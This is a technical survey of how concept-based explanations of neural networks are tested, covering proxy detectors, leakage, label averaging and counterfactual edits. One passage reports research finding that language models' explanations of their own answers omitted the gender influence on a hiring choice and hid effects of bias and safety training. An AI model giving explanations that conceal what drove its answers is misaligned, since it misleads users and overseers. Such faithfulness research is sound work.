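
High accuracy is even weaker evidence that a detector responds to the right concept when that concept is rare. If 2.5% of birds have a pink tail and an unrelated 2.5% have a hooked bill, a "pink tail" detector that responded to hooked bills would be right 95% of the time, because both are usually absent. Researchers can avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on pictures with the concept and on pictures without it. Balanced accuracy would be only 50% for the "pink tail" detector but still 95% for the "grey tail" detector.

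### Pictures in which two concepts differ

Heidemann and colleagues checked whether concept detectors trained on birds and German traffic signs were responding to correlated concepts. For each pair of concepts, they compared a detector's balanced accuracy on two sets of test pictures: those with both concepts or neither, and those with only one. A detector that has learned its own concept should do about equally well on both sets.

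For highly correlated bird concepts, accuracy was lower on pictures with only one of the two. For concepts that rarely occur together, such as a small and a medium-sized body, accuracy was higher on such pictures, as would be expected if detectors treated the absence of one concept as evidence for the other. The few testable pairs of traffic sign concepts showed hints of the same trend.

The researchers also removed concepts from individual pictures. After they deleted a bird's bill, the detectors for the bill's colour, length and shape still gave confident predictions. Two of the three did so even when the whole head was missing.

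The two tests can give conflicting results. On the traffic signs, the digits 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64. The detector for "2" was less accurate when only one of the digits was present, which suggests that it used the 1. But erasing the 1 barely changed either detector's output, while erasing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features contributed. In some of the models they trained, neither digit seemed to matter.

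The researchers generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes so that they could control the correlations, then tested the detectors on new pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. One pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The torus detector stayed accurate however often the two appeared together, but the icosphere detector got worse at correlations of about 0.9 and above, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the shapes always appeared together in training, the torus detector was 99.5% accurate and the icosphere detector 43.1%. The fault was milder at a correlation of 0.89, and an ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal it.

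A correlation between two concepts can also harm the detector of a third. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy fell to 45.1% for cubes and to 80.7% for cylinders, although cylinders were correlated with neither. The network probably uses some of the same features to recognise cubes and cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 18.3 points but did not help with cubes.

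The correlation at which detectors start to fail depends on the task and method. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), linear classifiers trained on a model's activations recovered concepts consistently up to a correlation of 0.5, but less reliably at higher correlations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that such classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it.

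Heidemann and colleagues, with some success, gave more weight in training to pictures that show only one of two correlated concepts. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% for icospheres and from 75.6% to 83.2% for cubes. But the method can't be used when two concepts always occur together, because there are no such pictures.

### Changing the rest of the picture

Another way to find a proxy is to change parts of the picture that should not matter. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that determines whether the concept is present. For "red tail", this is the tail. Their main measure keeps the local region fixed and changes everything else to move the detector's output as far as possible:

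score = average over concepts j of max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, where x′ equals x inside the region of concept j

The score is 0 if nothing outside the region affects the output, and 1 if changes there can always move the output from one extreme to the other.

Raman and colleagues first tested detectors on simple drawings of triangles and squares, in which the shape at one position was independent of the shapes elsewhere. In every network they tried, changes outside the region could reverse the detector's answer in at least 40% of cases. Their deepest network scored 1.00 on drawings with two shapes, despite being perfectly accurate on normal drawings.

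These scores show that the detectors are fragile, but not that they use a correlated concept, since the drawings contained no correlated concepts. The search for the most effective change can also produce pictures unlike the detector's usual inputs. Smaller changes still changed the output, but masking parts of real photographs gives more direct evidence that a detector relies on a correlated concept.

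In the bird pictures, hiding the relevant body part changed a detector's output about as much as hiding an unrelated part. In photographs of everyday objects, the difference was only 5%. One detector still gave a confident prediction of a tail's colour when the tail was completely hidden, perhaps because it used the colour of the chest. Raman and colleagues note that some pictures in the dataset also hide the tail, so a detector has to predict its colour from other parts.

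They also varied how many combinations of concepts a detector saw in training. With four shapes per drawing, detectors trained on half of the possible combinations had a 25% error, and they became fully robust only when training covered about 75% of the combinations. More drawings of the same combinations would not have helped, because the detectors already classified those perfectly. Several attempted fixes also failed, including a version of Heidemann and colleagues' weighting. On the birds, this weighting made detectors less sensitive to irrelevant parts, but it lowered their accuracy and did not make them more sensitive to the relevant parts.

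*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used this collection of bird pictures. Most researchers use a version prepared by Koh and colleagues, who gave every picture of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. This reduces noise, but it also labels a tail as grey in pictures that don't show the tail.

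Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these species labels match the original annotations of individual pictures in only about 82% of cases, so a detector that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82%. Standard detectors score about 95%, which they can achieve only by recognising the species and reporting its typical features.

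Saralajew and colleagues then built detectors that examine small patches of a picture, so that they could trace each output to one patch. With species labels, this patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual pictures, it was close for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. The head is the best guide to a bird's species, so with species labels it becomes a proxy for the belly, wings and tail. Even with individual labels, the patch for tail concepts was close to the tail only 8% of the time.

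### Leakage

A detector can also identify its concept correctly every time and still pass on unrelated information. Most detectors output a number between 0 and 1, and small differences between these numbers can carry that information. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's predicted value contains more information about the outcome than its true value does.

Suppose a model for the invented population of smokers and non-smokers has "cough" as its only concept, and its detector gives these outputs:

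| Group | Output for "cough" | Predicted cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who cough | 0.9 | 18.2% |
| Non-smokers who cough | 0.8 | 7.5% |
| Smokers who don't cough | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Non-smokers who don't cough | 0.1 | 0.2% |

If any output above 0.5 counts as a cough, the detector makes no mistakes. But the second half of the model can also use the output to distinguish smokers from nonsmokers, so its predictions are as good as if it had both concepts, even though an explanation would mention only coughing.

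Leakage is likely when developers train both halves of a model together, because they then minimise a combined error:

total error = λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the outcome)

If λ, the weight on concept accuracy during training, is small, the model can reduce its total loss by storing information about the outcome in the concept values. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models to report whether at least one of two concepts was present. With λ = 0.01, the output for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept. They warn that in a model that recommends cancer treatment, the value for "tumour grade" could similarly contain hidden evidence that the cancer has spread. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that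 encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage about the outcome as follows:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing a concept's value reduces that uncertainty. In the table above, knowing whether someone coughs removes about 20% of the uncertainty about cancer, and knowing the detector's output removes about 25%. The leakage is therefore about 0.05. A second score measures how much extra information a concept's value carries about the other concepts.

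Ordinary accuracy can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of shapes, both with perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the outcome. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other ended up 67 points less accurate than a model trained on the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their leakage score for the outcome and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

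Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025) propose another measure based on information theory and test it mainly on artificial data. The most recent approach, from Saralajew and colleagues, is easier to interpret. They train a simple classifier to identify the species from the detectors' outputs, then do the same with each output rounded to yes or no. For a standard bottleneck model trained on individual labels, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

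A concept embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a single score. One such model had an accuracy of 67.5%, but a classifier that used only the scores reached 52.2%, and 38.8% when the scores were rounded. Much of the model's accuracy therefore came from information that a user reading the scores would not see. The annotators' concept labels were enough to identify the species in only 37.5% of cases. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the annotations contain errors and a picture can show degrees of a concept that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

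Rounding the detectors' outputs to yes or no removes the hidden differences between them, but a detector can still rely on a proxy, such as using the wings to detect "grey tail". Even when detectors are trained separately from the outcome, they can still confuse strongly correlated concepts, as *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes.

### Replacing concepts with averages

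Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to correct the concept labels before training. They assume that the label (here, the species) causes the concepts, and that the concepts cause what is visible in the picture. A hidden confounder, such as the lighting, affects both the picture and the concepts that an annotator records:

species → true concepts → picture
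lighting → recorded concepts
lighting → picture

An annotator labelled the back of a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird, as green because of the colour of the picture and its reflections. A detector trained on many such labels could learn to recognise green light.

The correction has three steps:

1. Calculate the average recorded value of each concept for each species.
2. Train the detectors to predict these averages from the pictures.
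3. Train the second half of the model to predict the species from the detectors' outputs.

If the lighting is unrelated to the species, its influence is the same in every average:

E[recorded concept | species] = (part due to the species) + constant

Differences between the averages then reflect only the species. For the cormorant, the average for "green back" was 0.12, and the corrected detector gave 0.11, although the annotator had recorded 1. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%. In a simulation with known true concepts, ordinary detectors remained biased even with more data, while the correction brought the estimates closer to the truth.

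However, the lighting may be related to the species. Forest birds probably appear in green light more often than seabirds do, and an average over many pictures would preserve that error. The averages also have the same weakness as Koh and colleagues' majority votes, because every picture of a species gets the same value. The correction may therefore remove one proxy but encourage another, since a detector can then predict a tail's colour from the head, as Saralajew and colleagues found with the majority votes.

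It also depends on the label causing the concepts, an assumption that Bahadori and Heckerman state explicitly. This is reasonable for birds, whose species largely determines their plumage, and for coughing, since lung cancer causes coughs. In the invented population, the average for "cough" is 0.80 among people with cancer and 0.184 among the others. Smoking affects both cancer and coughing, which violates the requirement that the confounder be unrelated to the label. This makes little difference here, because 19% of people would cough if nobody had cancer, which is close to the 18.4% among people without cancer.

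The assumption is false for smoking. The average for "smoker" is 0.81 among people with cancer and 0.28 among the others, but cancer did not cause the smoking. The method would give 0.28 to all 9,630 people without cancer, although 2,700 of them smoke. It would treat the difference between a healthy smoker and a healthy non-smoker as noise, even though someone who wants to prevent cancer needs to know that difference.

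Training a detector on these averages makes the problem worse. Even if the input showed perfectly who smokes and who coughs, the detector's best estimate would be:

output for "smoker" = 0.28 + 0.53 × P(cancer | input)

The formula for "cough" has the same form, with 0.184 and 0.616. The outputs are then as follows.

| Group | Corrected "cough" | Corrected "smoker" |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who cough | 0.30 | 0.38 |
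| Non-smokers who cough | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Smokers who don't cough | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Non-smokers who don't cough | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The "smoker" detector gives a higher value to non-smokers who cough than to smokers who don't. Both detectors output rescaled versions of the cancer prediction. The "cough" detector still ranks everyone who coughs above everyone who doesn't, but only because their cancer risks follow the same order. With 200 species instead of two outcomes, the averages can preserve more differences between concepts, but each detector's best estimate is still an average over species, weighted by each species' probability.

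### Reading weights and correcting concepts

If the "grey tail" detector uses the wings, the weight that a bottleneck model gives to "grey tail" measures how much the wings matter. An ornithologist could correctly object that tails are useless for identifying this species, but be mistaken in thinking that the model relies on them. Similarly, a large weight for the corrected "smoker" concept would provide little information about smoking, because the concept's value is a rescaled cancer prediction.

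Correcting a concept by hand is also risky. In the leakage example, suppose a doctor confirms that a non-smoker has a cough and replaces the detector's 0.8 with 1. The detector was already right, so the doctor has added no information. But the model has learned to predict a risk of 7.5% at 0.8 and 18.2% at 0.9. If its prediction keeps rising with the value, the correction will more than double the patient's predicted risk.

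Some researchers defend leakage because a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need the extra information to make good predictions, as the cough model does when nobody has listed smoking. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless if the model retains all the relevant information and keeps information about each listed concept in that concept's own value. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can still increase the model's error by any amount, even when the model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first.

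They also tested corrections on the birds, using models with 50 listed concepts and a separate channel for other information. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Some models had been trained to predict well once every concept was correct, and for these, correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point. The increases were usually small. Adding a training penalty for corrections that made predictions worse reduced the share to 51.4%.

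Users rarely check all 50 concepts, so they are likely to stop at one of these intermediate points. Stopping there can cause errors even if every detector responds to the right concept. If grey wings and grey tails almost always occur together, correcting only the tail can give the model a combination that never appeared in its training data.

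## Testing an explanation by changing the input

To check a concept score, a researcher can change the concept in an input and see how the model responds. Goyal and colleagues did this when they repainted red bars green. The same test works for any explanation that predicts how a change in a concept affects the model:

1. Take an input x and make a counterfactual input x′, in which one concept has a new value.
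2. Run the model on both inputs and calculate the effect on the prediction, f(x′) − f(x).
3. Compare this effect with the one that the explanation gives.

Suppose a model reads a patient's message and gives probabilities of 60% for migraine, 30% for sinusitis and 10% for influenza. After an edit removes the headache, the probabilities become 40%, 40% and 20%. The effect of the edit is the change in each probability, (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). If an explanation predicted (−0.1, 0, +0.1), researchers could measure its error in three ways.

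| Measure | What it compares | Error in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Size and direction of the effect | 0.14 |
| Cosine distance | Direction only | 0.13 |
| Difference in length | Size only | 0.10 |

The average of the three is 0.13, and a perfect explanation would score 0.

The first step is the hardest because nobody has the message that the same patient would have written without a headache. Researchers can instead have a person or a language model edit the text, look for a similar real text, or estimate the effect statistically from concept labels.

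### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and kept the rest as it was. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one, or leave the waiter out. The collection grew to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

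The researchers trained BERT to predict the star ratings and compared six explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service on a review's predicted rating, the baseline randomly picks another review that praises the service and has the same labels for food, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts the original review's predicted rating from that of the other review. The two reviews can be about different restaurants and have nothing else in common.

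Only two of the six explanation methods, INLP and the S-Learner, matched this baseline on any of the three measures. INLP removes a concept from the model's activations, and the S-Learner is a statistical method.

The comparison favoured the baseline in some ways, because it was given the change to estimate and had estimated labels for all four concepts. TCAV had neither. It also tests only a small step, so there is little reason to expect its numbers to match the size of a real change. However, Abraham and colleagues also tested the difference in averages, which compares all reviews that praise the service with all those that criticise it. This method was also given the direction of the change, but it did worse than the baseline because it ignored the other concepts.

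### Edits by a language model and similar real texts

Human edits are slow and expensive. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to edit the restaurant reviews instead. They told it which concept to change and which ones to keep fixed. They also tested several forms of matching, which means finding a similar real review that already has the new concept value.

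The best of these used an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers trained it to place each review close to ChatGPT's correct edits of it and further from edits that changed the wrong concept. The table shows errors in explaining five rating models, measured against the human edits.

| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
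|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, given three example edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, given no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edits were clearly more accurate than matches, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster. The accuracy of matching depends on which texts are available. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of reviews, the encoder's error fell to 0.09, because the encoder could identify good matches but the original pool had rarely contained any.

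Averaging over ten texts helped every method, even random choice, because differences in style and length partly cancel out. Adding more matches eventually increases the error, since each is less similar than the last. With the trained encoder, the error began to rise after about 20 matches.

### When a concept is missing from the records

The S-Learner uses only concept labels. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from all the labelled concepts, then changes one label and recalculates the prediction. How well this works depends on whether the labels include everything that affects that output.

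For the model that predicts cancer only from smoking, the S-Learner can correctly give coughing a score of zero if the records include both smoking and coughing. If the records omit smoking, the S-Learner again gives coughing the false score of 3.8 points.

Matching on labels has the same weakness. Matching on the whole text can do better, because a patient's message may mention smoking even if nobody labelled it. An edit avoids the problem if it removes the mention of a cough and leaves the sentence about smoking unchanged.

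### Putting effects in the right order

Many explanations give scores on a scale of their own, so their size can't be compared with a change in probability. Gat and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness. An explanation meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect on the prediction:

score(change 1) > score(change 2) exactly when effect(change 1) > effect(change 2)

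The comparison uses scores averaged over possible datasets and effects averaged over inputs. Scores of 10 and 9 would be acceptable for effects of 5 points and 1 point.

They prove a theorem with two parts. The first is that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, provided that their errors average out:

f(substitute text) = f(true counterfactual) + error, where the average error is 0

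The average estimated effect then equals the true average effect, so the averages must also be in the right order. Estimates from a small sample can still be in the wrong order.

The second part concerns non-causal methods, which calculate a concept's score only from recorded inputs, the model's outputs and the labels for that concept. Every such method ranks concepts in the wrong order in some situation. The proof adds a hidden confounder that makes two different models behave identically on every record.

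Suppose adding a cough to a patient's message raises model A's prediction by 5 points and adding a fever raises it by 3. In the records, everyone with a cough writes from a clinic and everyone else writes from home, and the format of the message reveals which. Model B also adds 3 points for a fever, but it adds only 1 for a cough and 4 for a message from a clinic.

The two models give the same prediction for every recorded message, since a cough and a clinic always add 5 points together. A non-causal method must therefore give both models the same scores. If it correctly ranks coughing above fever for model A, it does so for model B as well. But adding a cough to a message from home raises model B's prediction by only 1 point, so fever has the larger effect. (The published proof has two signs the wrong way round, but swapping them repairs it.)

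Almost everything in the first part depends on the language model's editing errors averaging out. If the model always makes a cough milder instead of removing it, the estimated effect of coughing will always be too small, and averaging over more edits won't help. If the model edits fever correctly, fever may then rank above coughing even when coughing has the larger effect.

Matching can also violate the assumption. In the clinic example, every message with a cough comes from a clinic, so any match for a message from home changes both the cough and the location. The estimated effect for model B would be 5 points, when the true effect is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that matching is order-faithful when there is a hidden confounder, although an edit that changed only the cough would give the true effect.

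The method also needs a causal graph to determine which concepts an edit should keep fixed. Gat and colleagues expect a domain expert to supply the graph.

### Texts written from a known causal model

A human edit is itself only a guess at what the same person would have written. To avoid such guesses, Toker and colleagues created a world in which they knew the answer. They wrote a structural causal model and had GPT-4o, a language model, turn its values into texts:

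1. The equations and chance terms determine the value of every concept.
2. A persona (facts about the writer's work and life) and a template (an outline, in most cases taken from a real text) are drawn at random.
3. GPT-4o writes a text that contains all of these, on a setting that removes randomness from its choice of words.
4. For a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and recalculate everything that depends on it, with the same chance terms. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

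In their medical data, each symptom is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). The equation for headache is as follows, with the result rounded and kept between 0 and 2:

headache = 0.7 × migraine + 0.4 × sinusitis + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × congestion + chance

Suppose a patient has migraine, strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a chance term of 0.3. The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. If the researchers set light sensitivity to 0, the sum falls to 1.0, so the counterfactual message describes a mild headache and no light sensitivity.

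They built three datasets this way, with texts of 300 to 350 words on average.

| Text | Outcome to predict | One link between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with a nurse | No violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence | Gender affects department |
| Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Light sensitivity affects headache |
| Job applicant's personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Age affects work experience |

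Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values overall and 85% in the job applications. They gave the pairs an average of 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both texts.

The researchers then explained predictions from five models. Three smaller models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) were trained on the new data, and two general models (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) were used without further training. The researchers tested eight explanation methods, seven of which could explain individual predictions. Order agreement in the table is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranked the effects of two changes.

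| Method | Error | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, estimated concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, estimated concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, general language model | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (medical data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

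Linear erasure removes a concept from the model's internal values without changing the text. Toker and colleagues could apply it only to the medical data and the three smaller models, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. On those data and models alone, the average error was 0.65 for erasure, 0.59 for edits and 0.29 for the best form of matching. Order agreement was 0.46, 0.47 and 0.79, respectively.

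Guessing would put two effects in the right order about half the time, so an agreement of 0.49 looks no better than chance. Ties may explain part of this low score. For Llama-3.1 on the medical data, the edits scored only 0.10, far worse than guessing, which could happen if many edits left the prediction unchanged and ties counted as disagreements.

The eighth method, a version of ConceptSHAP that uses TCAV directions, ranks concepts only across a whole dataset. It ordered 33% to 45% of pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, while the best form of matching ordered 78% to 88% correctly.

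The winning method had an advantage with one of the five models it had to explain, because that model and the method's encoder were both DeBERTa models trained to predict the outcome. Its error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the job applications, edits had the lowest error, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the winning method. Matching was better overall, but its advantage is probably smaller than average when explaining a large general model.

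### Why edits won on one dataset and lost on the other

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each dataset defines the right answer. For the restaurant reviews, people wrote the reference texts by making small changes to an existing review, which is also how language models edit. A low error therefore partly reflected how closely the language model's edits resembled a person's. In the new data, the reference is a fresh text generated from the causal model. Matched texts come from that same process, while an editing model has to approximate it.

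Having to guess how other concepts respond to an edit can't be the main reason for the high error. The edits did worst on the medical data (an error of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the nurse interviews and 0.52 for the job applications), even though headache is the only symptom there that depends on other symptoms. The other two datasets have many such links between concepts.

Differences in wording may matter more. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so it changes more than the concept. In one published pair, the only symptom that differs is slight weakness, but the second post also describes the patient's work and her birdwatching in different words. The reference effect therefore includes the model's response to this rewording. GPT-4o also wrote the matched texts, while a different language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, made the edits. The matching methods also averaged over three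 texts, which had reduced errors on the restaurant reviews.

These results show that edits are a poor guide to how this particular text-writing process would respond to a change, but not that they are a poor guide to the model. If someone changes one sentence in a real message and the prediction moves by 20 points, the model responded to that sentence, whether or not the original writer would have written the message that way.

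### Removing a concept or replacing it

A counterfactual can remove a concept from the text or give it a different value, and the two can have quite different effects. The workers' star ratings for the restaurant reviews show how much this matters:

| Change | Food | Service |
|---|---|---|
| From negative to positive | +1.84 stars | +0.98 stars |
| From negative to not mentioned | +1.37 stars | +0.91 stars |
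| From positive to not mentioned | −1.02 stars | −0.53 stars |

Deleting a complaint about the service raised the rating almost as much as turning it into praise. Deleting praise had a smaller effect. An explanation that gives "service" a single score can't represent all three results.

Some concepts can't be meaningfully removed. A patient can have no headache, but a job applicant still has a gender even if the text doesn't mention it. For this reason, Toker and colleagues used erasure only on symptoms.

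In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used both removal and replacement to test the explanations language models give for their own answers. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age and personal traits but never gender.

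To quantify such cases, they calculate two values for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's effect on the model's answers, which they measure by the change in the answers' probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the gender swap, this is about 0.42, where 0 would mean no change. The second is how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two values across all the concepts, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that influence the model's answers.

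Researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of both bias and safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations misstated which evidence had affected the answer.

Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. This is difficult when concepts are correlated, especially if the edit removes a concept. Suppose a job application states the applicant's race and gives a name common in only one ethnic group. If an edit deletes the race, the model may still infer it from the name. The prediction would then hardly change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that race didn't influence it.

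Editors removing a concept are instructed to make its value impossible to determine while keeping the rest of the question the same. They can't do both in this application, because the name can also indicate the applicant's race. Deleting both the stated race and the name would hide the applicant's race, but the test would then measure the combined effect of race and name. Replacing the stated race and keeping the name creates a contradiction that the model may never have seen. Replacing both gives a realistic application, but the test again measures the combined effect.

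### Holding other concepts fixed or letting them respond

The same problem arises when one concept causes another. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their causal graph, coughing can make the throat sore. Editing the report to make the cough milder measures the direct effect of coughing on the prediction if the throat stays as sore as it was, and the total effect if the throat is allowed to improve too.

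Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 for both kinds of edit. When they told it to keep the sore throat fixed, it changed only the description of the cough. When they told it that a cough could affect the throat, it made the throat clearly better in one version and left it nearly the same in another. Either is possible for a single patient, but the average is right only if the throat improves as often in the edits as in real patients. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not get this proportion right.

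Which effect to measure depends on the purpose. In the job application data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education, which affects experience, certificates and volunteering. Changing the gender therefore has no effect on quality if education is held fixed, but the total effect is 0.369 (the sum of the absolute changes in the three outcome probabilities) if education is allowed to change with gender.

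DeBERTa's total response to gender was 0.432, which is close to the true figure. But the model could be reacting to gender itself or only to the education described in the text, so this number can't be used alone to tell whether it treats men and women with the same education differently. An employer worried about discrimination needs to hold education fixed when changing gender, while someone who wants to know how men's and women's scores would differ overall needs to let education change with gender.

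Toker and colleagues compared four editing instructions on the job applications. The results don't settle which is best, partly because the instructions overlap. They describe one instruction as holding all other concepts fixed, but the printed prompt allows linked concepts to change where consistency requires it. Its average error was 0.54. The instruction they chose for their other experiments, which names the concepts that may change in response and those that must not, had an error of 0.57. An instruction that names only the concept to change had a slightly higher error, 0.59.

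### Effects on the prediction and on the outcome

All of these methods estimate how the model's prediction would change, and even a perfect estimate can differ from how the outcome would change. The restaurant reviews are unusual because researchers could measure both changes. The outcome was the number of stars readers gave a text, so Abraham and colleagues asked people to rate the edited reviews. Changing the service from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average but BERT's predictions by 1.42. For food, the two figures were much closer, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explanation that gave service an effect of 1.42 stars would be correct about BERT but would overstate the effect on readers' ratings.

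Toker and colleagues could calculate the effect on the outcome for two of their datasets because they had written the equations. They found that the general models often responded less to race, gender and age than the smaller models did, and suggested that the companies' training against bias may be why. The figures only partly support this. Llama-3.1 responded weakly to every concept in the nurse interviews, including department and experience. GPT-4o responded to a nurse's race more than any other model did, with a sensitivity of 0.724 compared with a true effect of 0.484.

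In the medical data, as in the cough example, changing a symptom changes the prediction but can't change the disease, because the equations make the disease cause the symptom. When the researchers changed the headache in a patient's message, DeBERTa's probabilities for the three diseases moved by a total of 0.398 on average. That total counts each shift twice, as a gain for one disease and a loss for another, so about 20 percentage points moved between diagnoses. The total was 0.369 for GPT-4o and 0.530 for T5.

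An explanation that gave headache an effect of zero would be right about the disease, and this test would count it as an error.

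## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal values

When someone edits a patient's message to remove a cough, the wording around it usually changes too. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving the message alone and changing the numbers that the model computes from it:

1. Run the model on an input up to a chosen layer.
2. Change the activations in that layer so that they no longer indicate the concept, or indicate it more strongly.
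3. Run the rest of the model and compare the new prediction with the original one.

The difficulty lies in knowing which numbers stand for the concept.

### Setting a concept by hand

In a concept bottleneck model, each concept has its own number. If a researcher sets "cough" to 0 for the smoker who coughs and leaves "smoker" at 1, the prediction falls from 18.2% to 3.6%. This result is exact because the second half of the model receives only the concept values.

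However, this test does not check whether the detector responds to the concept it is named after. If a "grey tail" detector responds only to the wings, setting its output to 0 may change the predicted species, even though changing the tail's colour in the picture would not. A complete test therefore also has to edit the picture and check which concept values change.

The result also depends on which value is chosen. In the leakage example, the detector gave 0.2 for smokers without a cough and 0.1 for non-smokers without one. Setting the coughing smoker's value to 0.2 lowers her predicted risk by 14.6 points. Setting it to 0.1 lowers the risk by 18 points, because that value also indicates that she doesn't smoke. A value of 0 did not occur in training.

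### Retraining a model to forget a concept

Most models have no number labelled "cough". Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, instead retrained the language model BERT to forget one concept while remembering another that might be correlated with it, the control concept. They continued BERT's original training, in which it predicts hidden words and whether one sentence follows another, and added a classifier for each of the two concepts:

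total error = (error on the original tasks) + (error on the control concept) − λ × (error on the forgotten concept)

Because of the minus sign, training pushes BERT towards activations from which the classifier can't recognise the forgotten concept, while the classifier is still trained to recognise it. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this term. Feder and colleagues then trained one text classifier on the original BERT and another on the retrained version. They measured the concept's effect by how much the two text classifiers' probabilities differed on the same texts.

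To check the results, they used template sentences about people's moods, in which they could swap a person's gender or race without changing anything else. They also tested INLP, an erasure method that doesn't use control concepts. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction the classifier uses.

| Concept | Correlation with mood in the data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
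|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Almost none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | Almost none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP's estimate for race barely changed when the true effect grew almost 25-fold. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP overestimates effects because it doesn't protect the control concepts. But this can't be the whole reason, because the control concept in the first row was race, which had a true effect of only 0.014 in comparable data. Losing the information about race could hardly raise the estimate for gender from 0.086 to 0.313, so INLP probably damaged other information too.

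CausaLM also did well on product and film reviews. It estimated the effect of adjectives on predicted sentiment at 0.385, close to the 0.397 obtained by deleting the adjectives, while comparing reviews with more and fewer adjectives gave 0.01. But the method compares two separately trained classifiers, and the second may have learned to rely on other clues. Strictly speaking, the method shows what a classifier would do if it had never had access to the concept.

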